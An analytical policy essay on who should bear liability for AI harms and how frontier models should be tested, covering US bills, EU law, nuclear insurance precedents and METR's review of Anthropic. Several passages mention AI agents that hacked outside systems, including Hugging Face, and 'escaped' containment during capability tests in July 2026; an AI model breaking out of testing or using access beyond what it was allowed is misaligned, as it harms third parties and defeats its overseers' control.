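After the July 2026 breaches, Congress began to discuss who should be responsible for harm during testing. A charge under the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would be difficult because it requires intent. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, who once ran a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge under the statute as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thought companies would find it harder to claim ignorance after the second or third incident.

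On 30 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued that people who make a product recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. Hawley had already announced plans for a bill, and the next day he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsored the AI Agent Accountability Act.

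*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a bill that would amend the hacking statute. An operator would face civil and criminal liability for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute either one.

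Although Hawley calls AI a product, his bill does not rely on product liability. Nobody would have to prove a defect or a sale, so the bill could cover a prototype that never left the laboratory. The bill requires developers to take reasonable safeguards, which is a negligence standard, and adds criminal penalties. The July cases would probably come out differently under that standard. A prosecutor could easily argue that the internet connection in Anthropic's tests was unreasonable, but the case against OpenAI would depend on how closely the company was watching its models.

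Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged the senators to go further and adopt strict liability. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, released a draft bill along those lines a few days later. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

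The Trump administration also says it wants developers to be liable under existing law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, answered that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a human "and yet no one ...". If Weil is right, lawsuits over such acts would fail under the law the administration is relying on.

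### Harm done by a product: the AI LEAD Act

American judges still disagree about whether the patient whose allergy Larch left out of a summary could sue Dunmore over a defective product. Some legislators want to settle the question by statute.

The main federal attempt to let victims sue AI companies is the *AI LEAD Act* (S.2937), which Hawley introduced with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on 29 September 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a toy car, saying parents can sue the maker when a defective toy car injures their child.

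The bill defines every AI system as a product. It covers software that helps to make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards a set objective, whether by machine learning, statistics or "other algorithmic or computational methods". Larch qualifies, and a spreadsheet that a café owner uses to forecast milk orders apparently does too.

The definition of a "design" matters more to Dunmore. It includes the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so Dunmore would struggle to argue that nobody designed the omission of the allergy. Dunmore might still argue that a rare mistake is not, in the definition's words, the "usual result" of its process.

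The patient could win in any of four ways. She could show that Dunmore failed to take reasonable care over Larch's design, that it failed to take reasonable care over its warnings, or that Larch did not live up to an express promise. Her fourth option is strict liability, which applies if Larch was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. Dunmore would then have to pay even if it had "exercised all possible care".

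To prove a defective design, the patient would normally have to propose a reasonable alternative. Her lawyer might point out that ordinary software could have copied the allergy list, word for word, into every summary. But the bill applies this test to the reasonable-care claim and gives no test for a defect under the strict liability claim. Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer who is critical of the bill, asks what would count as a defect in software.

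A court could also infer a defect without identifying it if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Lanphear doubts that anyone can say what ordinarily happens with a large model, since its results vary with the training data, the safeguards and the prompt. That objection is weaker when the error is plain, as when a summary leaves out an allergy recorded on the first page. A user's death after months of conversation is much harder to attribute to a defect by inference alone.

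The hospital is a "deployer" under the bill. It would be liable as if it were the developer if it intentionally misused Larch, or if it substantially modified Larch in a way that Dunmore had not authorised or reasonably anticipated. Otherwise the court must dismiss the hospital from the case, provided that Dunmore is in court and able to pay. If Dunmore is insolvent or cannot be brought to court, the hospital can be liable in its place, so it has a reason to choose suppliers that are likely to stay in business.

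Companies currently shift much of this risk by contract. In *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the lawyer Lena Kempe advises AI companies to make clients indemnify them for lawsuits arising from the client's own changes or high-risk uses. The bill would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers or in terms of use. An indemnity for the client's own changes might survive that rule, but a clause making the hospital pay for Dunmore's faults probably would not.

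The freight company would get little from the bill. It lets individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue, but not companies, even though its definition of harm includes financial injury. The design test and the strict claim also concern the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", which poorly fits agents that escaped from a test.

Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass as written. Product liability has always belonged to the states, and senators filibustered an attempt to set uniform federal rules in the 1980s. This bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and it would let states go further. Companies would therefore not get the single national standard that might have won their support. The bill would also apply to new suits over harm from before it became law, which raises questions of fairness, according to Barnes & Thornburg's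 *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill tracker, still showed it in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats, who take control of both chambers that month, plan AI bills that may clarify when companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

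### Chatbot bills in the states

The New Jersey Assembly received a narrower bill, A5607, on 5 October 2026. It would set content and privacy rules for chatbot providers and expressly open chatbots to product liability claims, according to The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. A committee approved it on 19 October and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. Supporters say it follows the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model text that the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote with two other campaign groups.

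The Illinois bill *HB5044* would go further than ordinary product law. It would require chatbot providers to ensure that their chatbots do not injure users, and make the providers liable for any such injury, however careful they had been. Taken literally, the bill would not even require a user to prove a defect. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, told legislators that chatbots are not products and that Illinois's fraud and negligence laws already deal with bad actors. By then, the bill had been back in the House Rules Committee since March.

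Both bills are about chatbots, and the Illinois one protects users, but neither the freight company nor the poisoned townspeople ever used Larch. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, so a victim could collect the full damages from any one of the responsible companies.

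### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already chosen to treat AI as a product for liability purposes. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though substantially modifying one can bring it under the new rules.

The directive counts software as a product whether it runs on the customer's own machine or in the cloud, which settles the dispute about hosted models in Europe. Information itself is still not a product, so the directive does not cover the text of an e-book.

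A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it can keep learning after release, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work. The freight company would therefore have no claim. The poisoned townspeople's injuries would qualify, and the directive protects bystanders as well as customers, but they would still have to convince a court that people are entitled to expect Larch to resist a determined criminal.

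The directive's rules of evidence suit AI cases particularly well. Suppose a patient at a hospital in Lyon shows the court that her record mentions a penicillin allergy and Larch's summary omits it. That makes her claim plausible, so the court can order Dunmore to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume that Larch was defective if Dunmore refuses, if Larch broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. When the defect is clear and the injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

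The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure, especially because the technology is complex. Dunmore can rebut any of these presumptions, but will find that difficult if it cannot explain its own model. Lanphear notes that the AI LEAD Act is harsher on one point, since it treats a breach of safety rules as establishing a defect rather than raising a presumption of one.

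Dunmore's best protection is the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. This could matter a great deal for models whose abilities surprise their makers. But the standard is objective, so if a university had published a test that would have revealed the problem, Dunmore could not defend itself by saying its engineers had not read the paper. The defence is weaker for hosted models. Because Dunmore still controls hosted Larch, it would have to show that the defect remained undiscoverable after release. Member states may also withdraw the defence for particular kinds of product.

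The directive sets no ceiling on damages and does not let companies contract out of liability to victims. The 1985 directive allowed countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defects at no less than €70 million.

### Infrastructure and the nuclear precedent

Putting Dunmore on the American list of critical infrastructure would not change its liability, but other laws and court decisions often limit what operators of essential systems owe. In the New York blackout of 1977, a tenant named Julius Strauss fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. A jury in another case had found the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent in causing the blackout. New York's highest court still held in 1985 that the company owed Strauss nothing, because the landlord, not Strauss, was its customer for the stair lighting. The judges worried that the company's liability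 would otherwise have no limit. By the same reasoning, a hospital's patients might have no claim against Dunmore for a two-day outage, even if a grossly careless update caused it.

Nuclear power has the most elaborate scheme of this kind. In the 1950s American insurers would cover only a small part of the possible cost of a reactor accident, and electricity companies would not build reactors without more protection. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy the $60 million of insurance then available, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability at $560 million.

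The scheme now relies mostly on the industry's own money. Each large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of the country's roughly 95 large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. The insurance and contributions total about $16 billion, which is the limit on liability. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims if the money runs out. The government has largely phased out direct indemnity for commercial power reactors but still indemnifies contractors at its own nuclear sites.

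The insurance covers anyone who is legally liable for the accident, including the reactor's designer, so victims do not have to work out which company can pay. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up most of their defences and victims do not have to prove negligence. The commission has never made that declaration, even after Three Mile Island, where insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

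Suppose Congress copied the scheme for five frontier developers, requiring each to carry $500 million of insurance and to contribute $1.5 billion after a serious accident at any of them. If one of them, Larch, caused $10 billion of harm, its insurance and the five contributions would raise $8 billion, and victims would go without the other $2 billion unless Congress provided it. Larch would pay $1.5 billion of its own money, and its four rivals would pay a combined $6 billion for an accident they had not caused.

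The rivals would therefore want to know how Dunmore tests its models. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their shared liability gives them a financial reason to take the inspections seriously. Frontier developers would find mutual inspection harder because they compete directly, and an inspector from one would learn another's secrets. Nuclear operators also need a licence from a regulator that can shut them down. If Congress gave AI developers the liability cap without such a regulator, neither the courts nor an agency would put much pressure on them to take care.

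### What a precaution is worth

How much a cap weakens the incentive to take care depends on the amounts involved. Suppose Dunmore is about to release Larch's successor, and the release has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss to outsiders, which is an expected loss of $100 million. For $40 million, Dunmore could add monitoring that halves the chance. This would reduce the expected loss by $50 million, more than the monitoring costs, so Dunmore ought to buy it.

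The table shows Dunmore's expected cost, including the monitoring in cases where Dunmore buys it. The negligence figures assume that a court would find Dunmore negligent only if it released the model without monitoring, and that a negligent developer pays for the whole loss.

| Liability rule | Bill without monitoring | Bill with monitoring | Does Dunmore buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no cap | $100m | $90m | Yes |
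| Negligence, no cap | $100m | $40m | Yes |
| Strict, capped at $1bn | $10m | $45m | No |
| Negligence, capped at $1bn | $10m | $40m | No |
| Strict, Dunmore has only $3bn to lose | $30m | $55m | No |
| Negligence, Dunmore has only $3bn to lose | $30m | $40m | No |
| Research immunity | $0 | $40m | No |

A developer with $3 billion to lose behaves much like one whose liability is capped, because bankruptcy protects it from damages beyond that amount. In this example, Dunmore will buy the monitoring only if it has more than $4 billion at stake under negligence, or more than $8 billion under strict liability. The threshold is higher under strict liability because a careful developer still pays when an accident happens. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer covered the full $10 billion and charged Dunmore less for installing the monitoring. Insurance for $1 billion would have much the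 same effect as the cap.

Now suppose the release is worth $80 million to Dunmore before any of these costs. Even with the monitoring, it would cost $90 million, made up of $40 million in precautions and $50 million in expected harm, so it should not go ahead. Under uncapped strict liability, Dunmore would bear the whole $90 million and would cancel the release. Under negligence, it would go ahead, pay only for the monitoring, earn $40 million, and leave outsiders with the $50 million of expected harm.

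The result changes if the release would also bring $30 million of benefit to people who do not pay Dunmore for it, such as patients whose doctors find a diagnosis sooner. The total benefit would then be $110 million against costs of $90 million, so the release should go ahead. Negligence would allow it, but strict liability would still stop it, because Dunmore would have to pay for the harm to others and would earn nothing from the $30 million of benefit.

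### Strict liability for AI: Weil and Ball

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts apply strict liability to the most advanced AI systems by treating their training and deployment as abnormally dangerous activities. Weil wants developers to bear the expected cost of the harm because they know most about the risks and choose how much to spend on reducing them. Under negligence, a developer is liable only if it skipped some identifiable precaution, and nobody yet knows which precautions make a frontier model safe.

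The negligence figures in the table are also optimistic for claimants. Suppose Dunmore skips the monitoring and the $10 billion loss happens. The monitoring would have halved the risk, so there is a 50% chance that it would have prevented this loss. Civil claimants normally have to show that this was more likely than not, so with only the statistics they would narrowly fail, and Dunmore would pay nothing despite its carelessness. Under strict liability, they would not have to show that the monitoring would have prevented the loss.

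Strict liability does little about a disaster so large that no company could pay for it, or that left nobody to sue. Weil proposes letting juries add punitive damages after smaller accidents that revealed a danger of that kind. Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose it also carries a 1% chance of a related accident that does $10 million of damage. To make the developer bear the cost of the larger risk, the jury in the smaller accident would have to add $10 billion.

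That award would be a thousand times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom satisfy the Constitution. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. A legislature could change that requirement, but not the constitutional limit. Without punitive damages, Weil's proposal could still make developers pay for accidents they can afford, but it would work worst for the disasters that worry him most. He also proposes compulsory insurance, which would increase the amount a developer could pay.

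Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, opposes making tort law the main way of governing AI. He thinks general-purpose models are a poor target for it because much of the harm comes from what customers choose to do with them. He also thinks judges and juries in fifty states would in effect write AI policy case by case, after the fact and without much technical knowledge. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, should certify developers that chose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models.

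Ball's and Weil's positions conflict in the case of the poisoned town. If Dunmore held a certificate, Ball's proposal would protect it from the townspeople's suit, since a customer did the harm. Weil would make Dunmore pay. Ball can fairly ask why Dunmore should be treated differently from a computer maker, which does not pay for its customers' frauds. Unlike a computer maker, Dunmore supplied the skill, since the attacker knew little about hacking and could not have found the flaw without Larch. Dunmore could also see his account and could have refused him. The comparison with a computer maker is stronger where Larch only wrote an email that the criminal could have written himself.

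Ball's worry about juries applies more to negligence than to Weil's rule, which he opposes. In a negligence case, the jury has to decide how a frontier developer ought to test its models. Under Weil's rule, it only has to decide whether the model caused the harm and how much harm there was. Product liability is less simple than Weil's rule because the jury must also find a defect. Causation can be difficult too. If Larch was one of ten sources that helped the attacker, the jury has to decide how much Larch's help mattered.

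The strongest objection to strict liability concerns benefits to others, and Weil's side has a good reply. If the government paid Dunmore $15 million towards the release in the example, Dunmore would go ahead under strict liability and would still have to pay for any harm. Unlike weaker liability, the subsidy would reward the release's benefit rather than its danger. Officials would have to estimate each model's benefit in advance, but governments already subsidise research on rough estimates, so this could work. However, a legislature that enacted strict liability and left the subsidy for later would probably stop some releases that ought to happen.

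Ball's alternative also has a gap, because a protected developer is in the same position as the one with research immunity in the table, at least for harm that its customers do. It will therefore buy the monitoring only if its certifier insists, and certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason not to insist on expensive precautions. Ball relies on the government to withdraw a lax certifier's authority, which would expose its clients to lawsuits again. This threat would work only if officials noticed the laxity before the $10 billion accident, which would require some of the technical knowledge that Ball thinks juries lack.

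## Testing before release under each classification

A model can be tested before it harms anyone, whereas lawsuits over it can begin only afterward. Research, products and infrastructure each have their own tradition of who runs the tests, what triggers them and who can stop the work if the results are bad.

### Testing by label

Under a research regime, Dunmore would need approval from something like a biosafety committee to train Larch, and again to test its hacking ability. Everyday use of the finished model probably wouldn't count as research, because an engineer asking Larch to tidy up code isn't experimenting on it. The committee would see Larch again only when Dunmore registered the training run for its successor and listed Larch among the tools.

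Product law offers several approaches to testing. American carmakers, for example, certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later buys some cars, tests them and can order a recall. Under that system Dunmore would run its own tests, sign a declaration and start selling the same day.

European makers of riskier medical devices, such as pacemakers, need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. This arrangement failed with Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had approved the company's quality system, and the company hid the silicone before inspectors visited.

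Drug approval is stricter. An American drug company must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration and wait thirty days before first testing a new drug on people, and the agency can halt the trial. The company runs the trials, but the agency decides whether it may sell the drug. The agency approves each drug for a stated use, and the trials must show that the drug works for that use. Larch has no stated use, so officials copying this system could test it for particular dangers but could not weigh those dangers against a defined benefit.

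The critical infrastructure label does not trigger any testing, and utility regulators mostly review prices and new construction. Nuclear power is the strict infrastructure model. A plant needs an operating licence and has resident inspectors, and the regulator can order a shutdown. The licence covers running the reactor, whether or not anyone buys the electricity. A similar licence for Dunmore would cover Larch from the day its staff began using it, and perhaps from the start of training.

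| Label and model | What triggers a test | Who performs it | Who can say no | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research: review of an experiment | A plan to begin the experiment | The researchers assess the risk and a committee checks their work | The committee, before work starts | Training and testing, but probably not everyday use |
| Product: self-certification | Sale | The manufacturer | The manufacturer; a regulator can order a recall later | No |
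| Product: third-party assessment | Sale | An assessor that the manufacturer hires | The assessor, by withholding a certificate | Only if the law treats a company's own use like a sale |
| Product: drug approval | The first trial on people, then sale | The company, under the regulator's rules | The regulator, at both points | Only trials on people |
| Infrastructure: licence with inspection | Construction or operation | The operator, with inspectors on site | The regulator, at any time | Yes |

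In every row the company either does most of the testing itself or hires the assessor, so what triggers testing matters more than who does it. Dunmore's staff had used Larch for three months before its testers finished, and a rule requiring tests only before sale would have allowed that. Such a rule could also add to the danger, because the July 2026 breaches happened while companies were measuring how well their models could hack. A law that required hacking tests before every sale without regulating how companies ran them would lead to more tests of the kind that went wrong. A product regime for frontier models therefore needs something like a biosafety committee's check on containment.

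Updates also complicate testing, because Dunmore may alter hosted Larch every few weeks, whereas a car leaves the factory once. Retesting after every change would be impractical, but if retesting were never required, a company could certify a harmless version and then release improvements that make it dangerous.

### The EU AI Act as a hybrid

The EU's AI Act bases its rules for AI systems on the European product-safety law behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. Suppose Dunmore builds a tool on Larch that ranks job applicants. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so before selling the tool Dunmore must manage its risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the tool meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the developer can do this assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an independent notified body,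 and AI inside a medical device goes through the device's usual assessment, which often involves one.

Conformity assessment suits a tool with a known purpose but works poorly for a general-purpose model like Larch, so the Act covers such models in a separate chapter. All providers must document their models and inform the companies that build on them, with lighter requirements for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, generally those above the 10²⁵ threshold, must also evaluate them, including by having testers try to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Nobody has to approve these models before release. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also promise to send the European Commission a report on each of these models' risks, and often to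 bring in outside evaluators.

The model duties took effect on 2 August 2025, although developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or make the developer withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

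In December 2026 the Commission can therefore demand Larch's test results, but Dunmore has another year before its recruitment tool needs a CE mark. The rules now in force depart further from product law than the rest of the Act. They are closer to infrastructure supervision, because the duties continue for as long as the model is available and the regulator can inspect it. But unlike a reactor, Larch does not need a licence to start operating. The Commission's strongest powers apply once a model is on the market, and it is unclear how the Act treats purely internal use, which leaves a gap before release. Withdrawing Larch from the market would stop the hosted version but do little about copies of its weights.

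### Voluntary testing in the United States

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Godoy (2026), in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, reported that CAISI reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A company can decline to sign, and CAISI cannot stop a release.

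In May 2026, according to Godoy, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed giving these reviews more force by requiring companies to pass a review of their models' hacking and weapons abilities before winning government contracts. The rule would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Because the government would be acting as a customer, it could refuse a contract without a licensing law. But a company willing to forgo federal contracts could release its model without passing the review. The group also wanted mandatory requirements and a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

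President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a system, again voluntary, for companies to share models with the government before release. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* reports that the order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and decide which to repair first. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, had required companies to share safety test results. The newer arrangement may give officials a better look at a model because they can try it themselves, but only if the company agrees.

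On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not among them. The Accord provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The president had told the companies to "police yourselves", in the words of Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

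The Accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

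The Accord's audits most resemble third-party product assessment, but with two parts missing. A notified body checks a device against requirements that legislators wrote, whereas the companies will write the standards for their own controls, and have until a month after hiring the auditors to do so. A notified body can also withhold the certificate a manufacturer needs to sell its device. An auditor unhappy with Dunmore's controls could tell the board, but the board could release Larch's successor anyway. However, the Accord does not depend on a sale, so an auditor could examine models that only Dunmore's staff use. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

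### What METR saw inside Anthropic

An auditor's value depends on what the company lets it see. In 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR had unusually wide access to Anthropic while studying how much AI had sped up the company's own research. A product test would never cover that question, because it concerns internal use.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models. METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, which outsiders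 could not infer from product launches.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable choices of method gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

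Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers could not have known how close that judgment was. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

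METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the report, but that METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts.

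Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing methods that accelerate AI research would work against any effort to slow it, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. A government agency bound to secrecy could have read everything without revealing it to those competitors.

METR's position was weaker than an inspector's in other ways. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models' abilities. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that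 a nuclear plant inspector does not face.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, though officials could adjust the figure. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework covering their risk thresholds, the security of their models' weights and how they decide on release. They would also have to report safety incidents. The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations to continuously assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards.

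An under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, criteria for modifications, and rules for licensing the verifiers. The licence would be for the verifier, so Dunmore would not need one for Larch. The bill therefore resembles third-party product assessment, except that whether a developer needs a verifier depends on its size, and the assessments continue after release.

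Congress had not settled what the bill should require inside the laboratory. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models in response to the Hugging Face breach and was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If Congress does not pass the bill before January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

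Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint overlaps with the bill but gives more attention to how companies use their models internally. Rocco, in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, describes minimum federal standards for each developer's safety framework and independent checks on compliance. The government would also be able to see which frontier models companies use internally and how far they have automated their research. METR's findings support giving the government this information, because its assessment relied most on figures about how Anthropic's staff were using models inside the company.

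### Amodei's plans

Frontier developers disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a proposal in June under which an evaluator could not block a model. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The report also notes that most of what OpenAI's regime would need, including qualified assessors, did not exist yet.

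Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but it warns against overly broad powers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs. All three are products, but under American law carmakers certify their own designs, while aircraft designs and new drugs need government approval. Anthropic's June proposal is closer to the rules for aircraft and drugs.

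Amodei's position moved away from the product model in the autumn. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this argument into principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the company with employee-like access, a speed limit, and pacing the frontier. The government would be able to block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

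The power to block training resembles the review of a research proposal, and the resident evaluators resemble the inspectors at a nuclear plant. The waiting period has no close equivalent under any of the three classifications. It applies only to internal use, so Dunmore could in principle sell Larch to hospitals while its own engineers were still barred from using it to work on its successor.

The wait would matter more as AI research speeds up. Suppose Dunmore takes 300 days to build each generation, and a 75-day wait delays the next one by the full 75 days. The interval between generations grows by a quarter. If AI cuts the building time to 75 days, the same wait doubles the interval. In practice Dunmore would lose less, since its engineers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

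Enforcing the wait would require someone to decide whether a model was "much stronger" than the last. Even with eleven weeks and extensive private data, METR could say only that it would not have been surprised if a company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Judging the strength of one model is easier than measuring a company's rate of progress, but a developer would have a strong incentive to dispute a borderline result. A simple rule, such as a jump of a set size on agreed tests, would reduce disputes but encourage developers to release models just below the threshold.

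The plan had little support at the end of 2026. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any heavy-handed bill from the new Congress would have to survive a presidential veto, and sees this as a chance to pass lighter rules.

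### Delay and capture

Opponents of licensing argue that it delays useful models and protects the companies that can most easily afford it.

The cost of delay can be large. Suppose Larch's successor would be worth $200 million a month to its users, and a licensing review holds it back for three months, at a cost of $600 million. Suppose also that the model has a fault that garbles medical summaries and does $30 million of damage a month. If Dunmore notices after two months and corrects the hosted model overnight, the damage comes to $60 million, so even a review certain to catch the fault would not be worth the delay.

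Capture can happen when compliance costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so that the rule protects companies already in the market. A threshold like the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ operations spares the smallest developers, but a company that reaches it suddenly faces a cost its larger rivals paid long ago. Capture can also happen when the regulator comes to depend on the companies it oversees because they employ most of the experts. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, before the agency grounded the model for twenty months.

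David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. A market leader that asks for rules deserves some suspicion. The charge fits expensive mandatory testing better than the waiting period, which would do the most harm to the developer with the strongest new model and give its rivals time to catch up. The waiting period could still protect established companies if it made investors doubt that a newcomer could overtake them.

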